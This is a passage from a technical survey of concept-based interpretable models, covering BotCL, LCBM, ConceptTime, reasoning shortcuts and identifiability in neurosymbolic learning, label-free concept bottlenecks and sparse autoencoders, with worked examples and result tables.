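Incompleteness here means the smallest average error in reproducing the network's outputs from the concepts, and L is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a difference. If the reconstruction error is 0.1 and L is 3, the error in the outputs is at most 0.3. The bound is weak when L is large, as it can be in deep networks. A low bound also doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, since a layer's own neurons reconstruct it perfectly even if nobody can interpret them.

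### Contrast between classes

BotCL, short for Bottleneck Concept Learner, learns its concepts and its label predictor together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. An image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. Each concept has a learned prototype, which the model compares with every position in the grid to get an attention map showing where the concept appears. The concept's value is

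t = tanh(sum of its attention over the grid)

which is near 0 if the concept is absent and approaches 1 as the attention grows. A linear label predictor receives only these values.

One version makes up for the missing concept labels by rebuilding the image from the concept values. The other uses a contrastive loss, which makes concept values similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. For each pair of images, it rescales the concept values from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], multiplies the two images' values concept by concept, and adds up the products to get s. The loss is −ln σ(s) if the images share a class and −ln(1 − σ(s)) otherwise.

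This loss can penalise correct concept values, as the crow and raven example shows. With the concepts "black wing", "black beak" and "large", a crow is (1, 1, −1) and a raven is (1, 1, 1), so s = 1. The birds are different species, so the loss is 1.31 even though every concept value is correct. If they differed on two concepts, the loss would fall to 0.31. The contrastive loss therefore favours concepts that encode the class over concepts that related classes share.

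Three further penalties shape the concepts. One makes the image regions that activate a concept resemble each other, another makes different concepts respond to different features, and the third pushes concept values towards 0 or 1. Strengthening the third penalty lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues explain that the values also encode information such as how much area a concept covers. The formula allows this because total attention of 0.5 gives a value of 0.46 and total attention of 1 gives 0.76. If users read the value only as "present" or "absent", the area is extra information, as in concept leakage.

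On the 200 bird species, the contrastive version was 74.0% accurate, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network and 69.3% for the reconstruction version. Reconstruction did slightly better on handwritten digits, where the same strokes tend to appear in the same places. Accuracy fell below the ordinary network's with more than 200 classes, and training often failed when the number of concepts was large.

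Wang and colleagues also used the 15-shape images to compare BotCL with k-means clusters. With 15 concepts each, BotCL was 99.8% accurate and k-means was 74.7% accurate. But k-means scored higher on purity, which measures whether a concept covers only one shape. It scored 0.978, while BotCL scored 0.744 because its concepts often covered several shapes.

### The learnable concept-based model

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) argue that one number per concept holds too little information. Their learnable concept-based model (LCBM) gives each concept an embedding and processes an image as follows.

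1. A frozen, pretrained network extracts features from the image, and a small network for each concept turns them into an embedding v of 128 numbers.
2. The probability that the concept is active is σ(v · p), where p is the concept's learned prototype. The model uses this probability to draw a value of 0 or 1.
3. For each class, another network computes the concept's weight from its embedding. The class score is the sum of the weights of the active concepts.
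4. A decoder rebuilds the image from the embeddings of the active concepts.

The loss has three parts: the reconstruction error, the error in predicting the label, and a penalty on how often each concept is active. The penalty applies to a concept's average probability over a batch. If the target rate is 20%, a batch of five images meets it exactly when one has a probability of 1 and the other four have 0. Applying the penalty to every image separately would push each probability towards 0.2, which would make it unclear which images contain the concept.

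De Santis and colleagues call this last part "alignment" with human concepts, but it only controls how often a concept is active, and no term in the loss involves a human concept.

The explanation for a single prediction is a short weighted sum, but the weights come from embeddings that can contain any information about the image. In tests on two datasets, accuracy rose with embedding size, then levelled off. This suggests that some of the model's accuracy comes from information other than which concepts are active.

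### Prototypes for time series

Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, find concepts in recordings such as brain signals and phone movements. They first train a network to forecast the next value and its uncertainty. Their system, ConceptTime, cuts each recording where the forecasts fail most, describes each segment by statistics from the forecaster, and sorts the segments into 8 to 32 clusters, whose centres are the concepts. The classifier's only input is how close each segment is to each centre.

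ConceptTime detected epileptic seizures with 98.4% accuracy, about the same as the best ordinary model (98.3%). It was less accurate at recognising physical activities (88.9% against 97.3%) and sleep stages (78.2% against 85.9%). Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of statistics. On physical activities, the forecaster's average predictions and uncertainties gave 87.7%, while descriptions of the signal's raw shape gave 42.7%.

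Abeywickrama and colleagues say that their concept encoder cannot leak label information into the concepts, because they train the concepts without labels. This removes one cause of leakage, but sequentially trained models leaked even when that cause was absent. The researchers did not compare the clusters with human concepts or test them on users, so the results support only the claim that the concepts are predictive.

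### How discovered concepts compare with annotated ones

De Santis and colleagues compared their model with self-explaining networks and BotCL on seven image datasets. The table gives task accuracy averaged over three runs, and the BotCL results are for its contrastive version. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively.

| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | LCBM | Self-explaining network | BotCL |
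|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit parity | 10 | 98.6% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Digit addition | 10 | 73.5% | 75.4% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.5% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 59.5% | 57.9% | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 57.6% | 57.8% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| Birds | 112 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 44.8% | 51.1% |

LCBM's advantage was largest with few concepts for many classes. On birds it was 7.4 points behind the ordinary network, although De Santis and colleagues state that it always comes within one or two points. With a larger pretrained network, the gap on birds shrank to 0.6 points. BotCL's 51.1% on birds is also far below the 74.0% its developers reported, so these rankings depend heavily on the set-up.

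Five of the datasets have human annotations that can be used to test the discovered concepts. Since nobody knows in advance which discovered concept corresponds to which annotated one, best-match evaluation uses an algorithm to pair each annotated concept with a different discovered one to maximize total agreement.

F1 measures the agreement between a discovered concept and an annotated one, and is 1 for a perfect match. If an annotated concept holds in 100 images, a discovered one is active in 120, and 66 images are in both groups, F1 is 2 × 66 / (100 + 120) = 0.60. The concept alignment score (CAS) instead clusters the concept representations and measures how consistently the images in a cluster share an annotated value.

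| Dataset | LCBM, F1 | Self-explaining network, F1 | BotCL, F1 | LCBM, CAS | Self-explaining network, CAS | BotCL, CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit parity | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Digit addition | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Skin lesions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Birds | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

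LCBM's concepts were closest to the annotations, but their F1 scores were only 0.88 out of 1 on digit parity and 0.55 on birds. The comparison included no model trained on the annotations, so it does not show how much such training would raise these scores. A method that used the vision-language model CLIP to label concepts tied with LCBM on skin lesions and came second on birds and CIFAR-100. The self-explaining network was second on both digit datasets, although the text describes the CLIP method as the runner-up throughout.

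Most of these tests were also fairly easy. Only the bird dataset has annotations for attributes such as wing colour. In the other datasets, the annotated concepts are categories, such as the digit itself or the type of lesion. The 20 concepts for CIFAR-100 are broad groups of its 100 classes, so the task labels already determine them. Even so, the best F1 on CIFAR-100 was 0.60.

F1 also depends on how common a concept is. A unit that is always active scores 0.18 for a concept present in 10% of images and 0.67 for one present in half. A score of 0.55 is hard to interpret without such a baseline for each dataset. Best-match evaluation can also understate a method's performance, since it gives no credit for a sensible concept that nobody annotated.

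On the digit parity task, BotCL was slightly more accurate than LCBM, but its concepts matched the digits much less well (0.47 against 0.88). Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the concepts a person would use.

### Naming a concept afterwards

A discovered concept starts as a numbered unit. To name it, a person usually looks at the few images that activate it most, sometimes with the relevant regions highlighted, and describes what they have in common. Sinha and Zhang consider models with discovered concepts less trustworthy than models trained on concept annotations.

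The main risk is that the name fits only the images the person saw. Suppose a unit is active in 200 images, and the ten that activate it most strongly all show trucks. The person names the unit "truck", although 120 of the other images show something else. Explanations that use this name will then be wrong for most of the images that activate the unit.

Something similar may have happened in LCBM. De Santis and colleagues describe one CIFAR-100 concept as trucks, but it was also active for a photograph of a turtle. They treat this as a mistake by the model, though the unit may represent something broader than trucks. In digit addition, the images that most activated the concept for "9" all contained two nines. Someone judging from those images alone might name the concept "two nines", although it also responds to a single nine.

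Abeywickrama and colleagues warn of a more serious version of this problem in medicine and industry, where a prototype may reflect a sensor fault as easily as a physiological event. If a clinician gave a medical name to a prototype that reflected a sensor fault, the explanation would become more convincing but less accurate.

Changing a concept and observing the effect is a stronger test of whether its name is accurate. When Wang and colleagues switched off a BotCL concept that seemed to represent the vertical stroke of a 9, the decoder produced something like a 0. Switching off a "yellow head" concept made the model retrieve more black-headed birds as similar images.

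Yeh and colleagues added phrases associated with each concept to film reviews. The average predicted score, initially 0.516, fell to 0.103 with phrases from a concept that seemed to express direct criticism and rose to 0.678 with phrases from one that seemed to express praise. However, phrases such as "wasting my time" would probably lower the score predicted by any competent review classifier, whatever its internal concepts.

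Unnamed concepts are also harder to correct and to test for leakage. A user cannot replace a concept with its true value until someone has decided what would make it true, and most leakage scores need true values too. De Santis and colleagues therefore tested their model by swapping concept values at random. Accuracy fell considerably on five of the seven datasets, so the model does use its concepts there, but this does not show that a person could correct them.

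### What users understood

Wang and colleagues showed people images with a concept's regions highlighted and asked them to choose a phrase that described the concept, or "none of them". At least 20 people judged each concept. For comparison, the researchers also showed random scribbles and regions they had marked by hand. They measured agreement as how often two people chose exactly the same phrases.

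| Highlighted regions | Digits: found a description | Digits: agreement | Birds: found a description | Birds: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the researchers | 100% | 84% | 95% | 60% |
| BotCL | 83% | 58% | 87% | 53% |
| Random scribbles | 12% | 16% | 21% | 20% |

People usually found something to describe in BotCL's concepts. On birds, they agreed on the description almost as often as they did for the hand-marked regions, but two people still chose different phrases nearly half the time, so a concept's name depends partly on who describes it.

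De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people, mostly in their twenties, to compare LCBM with BotCL. They had to find the image that did not belong in a set, choose another image that did, and name the concept in one or two words. With LCBM's concepts, participants were up to 25 percentage points better at finding the odd image and up to 64 points better at completing the set. They also gave more similar names to the same concept. The questions used the images that activated each concept most, so the results show that those images had a recognisable theme, but not how well it described the other images in which the concept was active.

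## Why a correct answer does not fix what a concept means

A model trained only on inputs and answers can get every answer right even when its concepts don't mean what people take them to mean. For example, suppose the input is two bits, a and b, and the answer is "a xor b", which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. If the encoder outputs the opposite of each bit, the xor of its outputs is still the correct answer.

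| a | b | a xor b | Encoder outputs | xor of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The answers are the same as with a correct encoder, so the task loss is too, and collecting more examples would not help.

If the model also learns the rule, it can answer correctly in more ways. The encoder can flip only a, provided the label predictor learns to answer 1 when the two outputs are equal. An encoder that processes both bits together can also put a xor b in its first output and always 0 in its second, and the label predictor then copies the first. This last solution is worse than the flips because someone who checks a few examples can discover that an output means "not a" and rename it, but no renaming recovers a and b from a xor b.

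### Digits from sums and from parity

MNIST-Addition, where the Deep Concept Reasoner learned digits without digit labels, is a much more favourable case. Suppose one encoder assigns one of ten symbols to each image separately, and the training data include all 100 pairs of digits. If 3 and 5 had the same symbol, the label predictor would receive the same input for 3 + 0 and 5 + 0 and would get at least one sum wrong. The same argument works for any two digits, so a model with perfect accuracy must use ten different symbols.

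If the model learns the rule, the sums don't determine which symbol stands for which digit. There are 10! = 3,628,800 equally good assignments, each with its own addition table. If the model already has the rule of addition, only one assignment works. Two 3s must add up to 6, for instance, so the encoder has to give 3 the value 3.

If the model predicts only whether the sum is odd, it needs just two symbols, one for even digits and one for odd digits. Replacing a 3 with a 7 never changes the answer, so the labels cannot distinguish them. Even giving the model the correct rule does not help much. An encoder can map each even digit to any of the five even values and each odd digit to any of the five odd values, so 5^10 encoders get every answer right. Swapping even and odd values throughout also works, which doubles the number to 19,531,250. Only one of these encoders identifies every digit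 correctly.

The good result for addition also depends on processing the images separately. An encoder that receives both images can output 4 and 4 for a 3 and a 5, which still gives the correct sum. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of model on all pairs of digits, with the rule of addition built in, until they had 30 nearly perfect runs of each. Depending on the kind of model, between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned wrong digits. None did when the model had to predict each digit from its own image alone.

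The result was the same for the xor of three bits, where every run failed without separate processing and none failed with it. But separate processing would not have worked for two bits. A single network applied to each bit in turn can flip all of them or none. Training rules out flipping three bits because that reverses the answer, but it cannot rule out flipping two, which leaves the answer unchanged.

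### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues call these solutions reasoning shortcuts. A reasoning shortcut fits the training labels as well as any model can, but its concepts do not match the true ones. In their example, a self-driving car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. But if an ambulance uses the same concepts with an extra rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, it could drive into pedestrians.

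They also show how to count shortcuts when the rule is fixed. Let g be the true concept values, α(g) the values the encoder outputs for them, and β the rule. The number of deterministic encoders that fit the data is the number of functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Only one of the functions that lead to the right answer is the correct encoder, and the rest are shortcuts. For the xor of two bits, an encoder can map each of the four inputs to either of the two bit pairs with the right xor, so there are 2^4 = 16 functions and 15 of them are shortcuts. The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the encoder's architecture, any of which a developer can try to change.

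Shortcuts are easier when some combinations of concepts are missing from the training data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints and gives a small addition problem in which a model can swap 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 only appear together, as in 1 + 2 = 3, the swap does not change any sum. Marconato and colleagues tested a larger case with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. One kind of model had an F1 of 0.99 for the sums and almost zero for the digits, even though it processed each digit separately.

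They found a similar pattern in real driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, a model with built-in traffic rules had an F1 of 0.71 for actions and 0.39 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 0.61 but lowered the action score to 0.68. A developer who chose between these models by action score alone would pick the one that predicted concepts less well.

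### When the model also learns the rule

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to models that learn the rule as well as the concepts. They accept any reordering of the concepts and any one-to-one renaming of a concept's values, as long as the rule changes to match, because people have to name unlabelled concepts afterwards anyway. For example, a model may flip one bit of the xor if it learns the matching rule. Any other solution that fits the training data perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut, whether the concepts, the rule or both are wrong.

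The number of joint shortcuts is the number of encoder and rule pairs that fit the data, minus the number of acceptable pairs. The table gives these counts, most of them approximate, for predicting the parity of a sum when the task uses only the first few digits.

| Digits used | Shortcuts with the rule fixed | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused parts of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
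| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 4.2 million |

The third column is so large mainly because it counts rules separately even when they differ only on symbols the encoder never outputs. Without these duplicates, learning the rule doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by 16 for eight.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the data perfectly has acceptable concepts and an acceptable rule. The theorem has three conditions:

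- The input determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- When two concept values lead to different answers, the label predictor is never more confident about a mixture of them than about the values themselves.

The second condition excludes incomplete concept sets. Checking whether the count is zero also requires knowing the true concepts, the true rule and which combinations occur. This is hard when nobody has labelled the concepts.

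The experiments compared addition, which has no joint shortcuts when the model processes digits separately, with parity, which has many. None of the models below had concept labels. The rule score measures how well the learned rule works on the true digits, using the best possible matching of symbols to digits. All figures are F1 scores.

| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: digits | Sum: rule | Parity: answers | Parity: digits | Parity: rule |
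|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule built in | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Learned truth table, fuzzy logic | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Learned truth table, probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The digit score of 0.07 matches that of a model with one symbol for even digits and another for odd digits. Matching each symbol to a single digit gives an F1 of 1/3 for those two digits and 0 for the other eight, an average of 0.067. The models had apparently learned this solution, which is the simplest. On a third task, classifying images of three-dimensional objects, the answers scored 0.99 while the concepts scored at most 0.25.

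Even on addition, a model could learn poor concepts and still predict the sums well. The concept bottleneck in the table was trained with an extra term that encouraged it to use all its symbols. Without this term, its digit score fell to 0.74 while its score for the sums stayed at 0.98. The theorem does not rule this out because it applies only to models that fit the data perfectly, and real training can stop just short of a perfect fit.

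Joint shortcuts can also cause wrong answers on new combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on parity, leaving out pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Such a model can learn to subtract the second digit's parity from the first's. This gives the right answer for all the training pairs, but −1 instead of 1 for the missing ones. They then added labels for the digits, trained the label predictor directly on true digits and their answers, or did both.

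| Training help | Answers on familiar pairs (F1) | Answers on missing pairs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digit labels only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A model can predict concepts correctly and still learn the wrong rule if more than one rule fits the training data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) also points out that training with concept labels can produce high concept accuracy without the model learning the correct rule.

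### How a shortcut differs from leakage

A reasoning shortcut gives concepts the wrong meaning, but unlike leakage, it can do so without encoding extra information. In the xor example, the encoder's hard outputs are "not a" and "not b". The values of a and b fully determine these outputs, so every leakage score that compares them with the true concepts is zero, yet concept accuracy is 0%. By contrast, the hidden-bit model described earlier has perfect concept accuracy, but its outputs leak.

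The parity models may carry too little information. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits, but a symbol for "even" or "odd" carries only one. Rounding the outputs removes much of the leakage in soft models, but it cannot restore the missing information.

The two problems are easy to confuse because interventions can fail in both cases. When a = 1 and b = 0, the flipped encoder outputs 0 and 1, and the model correctly predicts 1. If an expert corrects only the first output, the model receives 1 and 1 and wrongly predicts 0. Correcting the second output too restores the correct prediction.

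A model that flips only a and learns the matching rule does worse. It is wrong every time someone enters both true bits, although nothing has leaked. Parisini and colleagues' claim that a fall in accuracy after such corrections always indicates leakage therefore holds only if each output already represents the concept it is named after. Training on concept labels normally ensures this, but nothing guarantees it when a model discovers its own concepts.

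### What inputs alone can settle

If answers don't determine the concepts, one might hope to find them in the structure of the inputs. A well-known theorem limits this hope. It concerns disentangled representations, in which each learned number changes with only one underlying factor, such as an object's size or brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider two or more continuous factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that are independent of one another, so that

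p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d)

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" proves that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though each part of f(z) depends on every part of z almost everywhere.

For example, suppose size s and brightness b are independent standard normal variables. Then (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. One image generator could start from size and brightness and another from the two mixtures, and both could produce exactly the same collection of images. A method that learns only from the images cannot determine which pair of factors generated them.

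The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the images could come from any generator and that the method has no other information. It does not rule out success when a method's built-in assumptions happen to fit the data, and it does not cover methods that also use labels.

The researchers tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without labels for the true factors.

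### Assumptions that identify concepts

More recent work looks for assumptions strong enough to determine the concepts. A concept is identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly must recover it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) establishes identifiability by comparing classes. Its example uses a 1 to show that a concept varies with the class.

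| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The main condition, structural diversity, requires that for each concept, some class involves it and some other class or group of classes involves every concept except that one. Concept 1 meets the condition because class 1 involves it, while class 3 involves concepts 2 and 3 but not concept 1. Under this and some more technical conditions, a model can recover every class-dependent concept up to order and a one-to-one rescaling.

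This is consistent with the earlier results. Zheng and colleagues' model must reproduce the full distribution of inputs in each class, with as few links between classes and concepts as possible, whereas a classifier can ignore anything that does not help predict the label. They also assume that the concepts are independent once the class is known, so the theorem does not apply if, say, larger birds within a species also tend to be darker.

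Even when structural diversity fails for some concepts, the theory guarantees that, for any two classes, a model can separate the concepts found in only one of them from the concepts of the other class. But if every dog breed in a dataset shares the same features, such as barking and fur, a model cannot learn those features individually by comparing breeds.

On synthetic data, the recovered concepts correlated better with the true ones when the conditions held. On pictures of clothing, changing one learned concept altered sleeve length or heel height. These interpretations came from looking at the altered pictures, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with labels.

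*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) splits the problem into two steps. The first uses causal representation learning, a family of methods that recover underlying variables from data under assumptions about how those variables behave, for example over time. These methods leave the variables unnamed and in an arbitrary order, so the second step uses a small number of labelled examples to match each concept to a variable. For each concept, it fits a regression on all the variables, with a penalty that favours using only one.

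They prove how many labelled examples are enough to match concepts to variables, provided the first step has worked and the variables are only weakly correlated. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. In the simplest version, with a 5% risk of error and everything else equal, going from 10 concepts to 1,000 raises the number by only about 80%. The table shows how often the simplest version matched a concept to the wrong variable.

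| Data and method for the first step | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| Images of 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Images of 3D objects, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The number of labels needed depended heavily on the first step. A variable can be matched to the right concept and still represent it inaccurately. With 10,000 labelled examples from the synthetic data, iVAE's variables were all matched to the right concepts, but they explained only 28% of the variation in the true values, compared with 77% for DMS-VAE.

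### Extra tasks, uncertainty and a few labels

Another approach is to train the same concepts on several tasks, because a shortcut then has to work for all of them. In the two-bit example, adding the task "a and b" rules out flipping both bits, since the answer for two 1s would change from 1 to 0. Marconato and colleagues tested this with three pairs of digits and fixed rules. Digit scores were close to zero for models that learned only to add, between 0.38 and 0.78 for models that learned only to multiply, and at least 0.98 for models that learned both. Training on both tasks gave the largest gain of any remedy that needed no concept labels, but it requires a second task that uses the same concepts in a different way.

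Reconstructing the input should also help, because a model cannot redraw a 3 from the concept "odd" alone. In the parity task with a fixed rule, requiring a different symbol for each digit would reduce the 19,531,250 possible encoders to 28,800. But when Bortolotti and colleagues added reconstruction to models that learned the rule, neither the concepts nor the rule improved, possibly because the decoder also received separate variables for handwriting style, which could carry the digit's identity. Contrastive training, which gives altered copies of an image similar concept values, stopped the models from merging digits but did not give the digits the right meanings.

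A model's concept probabilities could instead reflect uncertainty about what the concepts mean. If flipped and unflipped bits explain the data equally well, 0.5 is a reasonable probability for each bit. Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS, a method that trains several concept encoders for one rule so that their disagreements reveal ambiguous concepts. This raised the digit score on parity from 0.07 to 0.30, but on addition, where there was no ambiguity, it lowered the score for the sums from 0.91 to 0.76.

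Concept labels address the problem most directly, but a few may not be enough. In Marconato and colleagues' test with 16 digit pairs, labelling some of the concepts left two of the three kinds of model with digit scores near zero. Adding a term that encouraged the models to use all the digits raised those two scores to 0.88 and 0.99. The third kind of model reached only 0.42 with both, and the researchers concluded that no general recipe exists.

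Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, doubt that the known conditions for identifying concepts hold at scale, and rely on a small set of expert labels instead. They start from the features of a large pretrained image network, either CLIP or DINO, in which similar images lie close together. A Gaussian process then extends the labels to other images by predicting each value from nearby examples, and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The table gives concept F1 scores, with 340 labelled images for each dataset in the first three columns.

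| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck | New method, CLIP | New method, DINO | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On skin lesions and birds, the best result with 340 labelled images beat an ordinary bottleneck trained on thousands. Part of the advantage came from pretrained features, which the ordinary bottleneck lacked. The new method's probabilities were also much better calibrated, with errors of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for the ordinary bottleneck given the same number of labelled images. The better calibration made it possible to ask the experts about the concepts with the most uncertain predictions, which improved the results further.

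## Concepts named by vision-language models and sparse autoencoders

Even 340 labelled images require an expert and an agreed list of concepts. Other methods work without a human annotator. A language model generates the concepts, or an algorithm extracts them from a trained network, and a second model predicts which images show them. This makes concept bottlenecks practical for datasets with over a million images. But the concept labels may be wrong, and a long enough list of concepts may not restrict the label predictor at all.

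### The label-free pipeline

Most of these methods rely on CLIP, a vision-language model with one network for images and another for text. CLIP is trained on captioned pictures to give an image and a fitting description similar vectors. A concept's score for an image is found by multiplying their vectors component by component and adding up the results. If an image has the vector (0.6, 0.8), "black wing" has (0.8, 0.6) and "red beak" has (1, 0), the scores are 0.96 and 0.60, so "black wing" fits the image better.

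*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP to turn an existing image network into a concept bottleneck model.

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the features that matter most for recognising each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to another concept, or apparently absent from the training images.
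2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept.
3. A linear concept encoder learns to compute one number per concept from the existing network's features. Its training objective is for each number to rise and fall across the images as CLIP's score does.
4. A sparse linear label predictor learns to predict the class from these numbers, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

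In the third step, the method standardises both sets of numbers and cubes them before comparing them. A score two standard deviations above average becomes 8, while a score half a standard deviation above average becomes 0.125, so the match depends mainly on the images where the concept is clearest. The method drops any concept whose similarity to CLIP's scores stays below 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1.

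| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, sparse last layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The bottleneck was 2 to 5 points less accurate than the ordinary network. On three datasets, it was more accurate than an ordinary network with an equally sparse last layer. For the bird dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues did not use the dataset's own concept names or annotations, although the underlying network had already learned to recognise the 200 species.

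*Language in a Bottle* (2022) uses GPT-3 to write sentences about each class. A single linear layer then predicts the class from CLIP's scores for how well the image matches each sentence. CLIP stays unchanged, so there is no concept encoder to train.

### Concepts as directions in a trained network

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) also adds a bottleneck to a finished network. It represents each concept as a direction in the space of the network's features. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists several ways to find such directions. The simplest takes the average features of images that show the concept, subtracts the average for images that do not, and scales the result to length 1. If the averages are (3, 1) and (0, −3), the difference is (3, 4) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). An image with features (2, 1) then scores 2.0 on the concept.

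This still requires example images for each concept. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, the text vector of a phrase can serve as the direction instead, with no example images. The phrases can come from ConceptNet, a public database of how everyday terms relate. An interpretable predictor then computes the label from the concept scores, and a domain expert can edit any weight that looks wrong. A variant adds a residual path that bypasses the concepts to recover accuracy.

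### Labels from an object detector

CLIP can score any phrase, including ones that no image could show, such as "loud music" from Oikarinen and colleagues' concept lists. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around each object matching a phrase.

GPT-3 again generates concepts for each class, and the detector searches that class's images for them. The method keeps boxes above a confidence threshold and deletes any concept the detector never finds. The concept encoder learns from the resulting yes-or-no labels. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept, which should help the encoder base its predictions on the right part of the image.

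Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against the bird annotations. Of the concepts it reported, 72% were annotated as present (precision), and it found 97% of all the concepts annotated as present (recall).

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far start from words. A sparse autoencoder starts from a trained network and finds unnamed features in it. It is a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few features at a time, chosen from a large pool. For activations a, it computes

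h = ReLU(W_E (a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b_D

where h contains the feature values, â is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W and vectors b are learned. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values), where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

For example, let a = (3, 4), and let three features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild a exactly with values of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can do it alone with a value of 5. The penalty is lower for 5 than for 7, so the autoencoder uses only the third feature. The pool usually contains more features than the network has units, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units.

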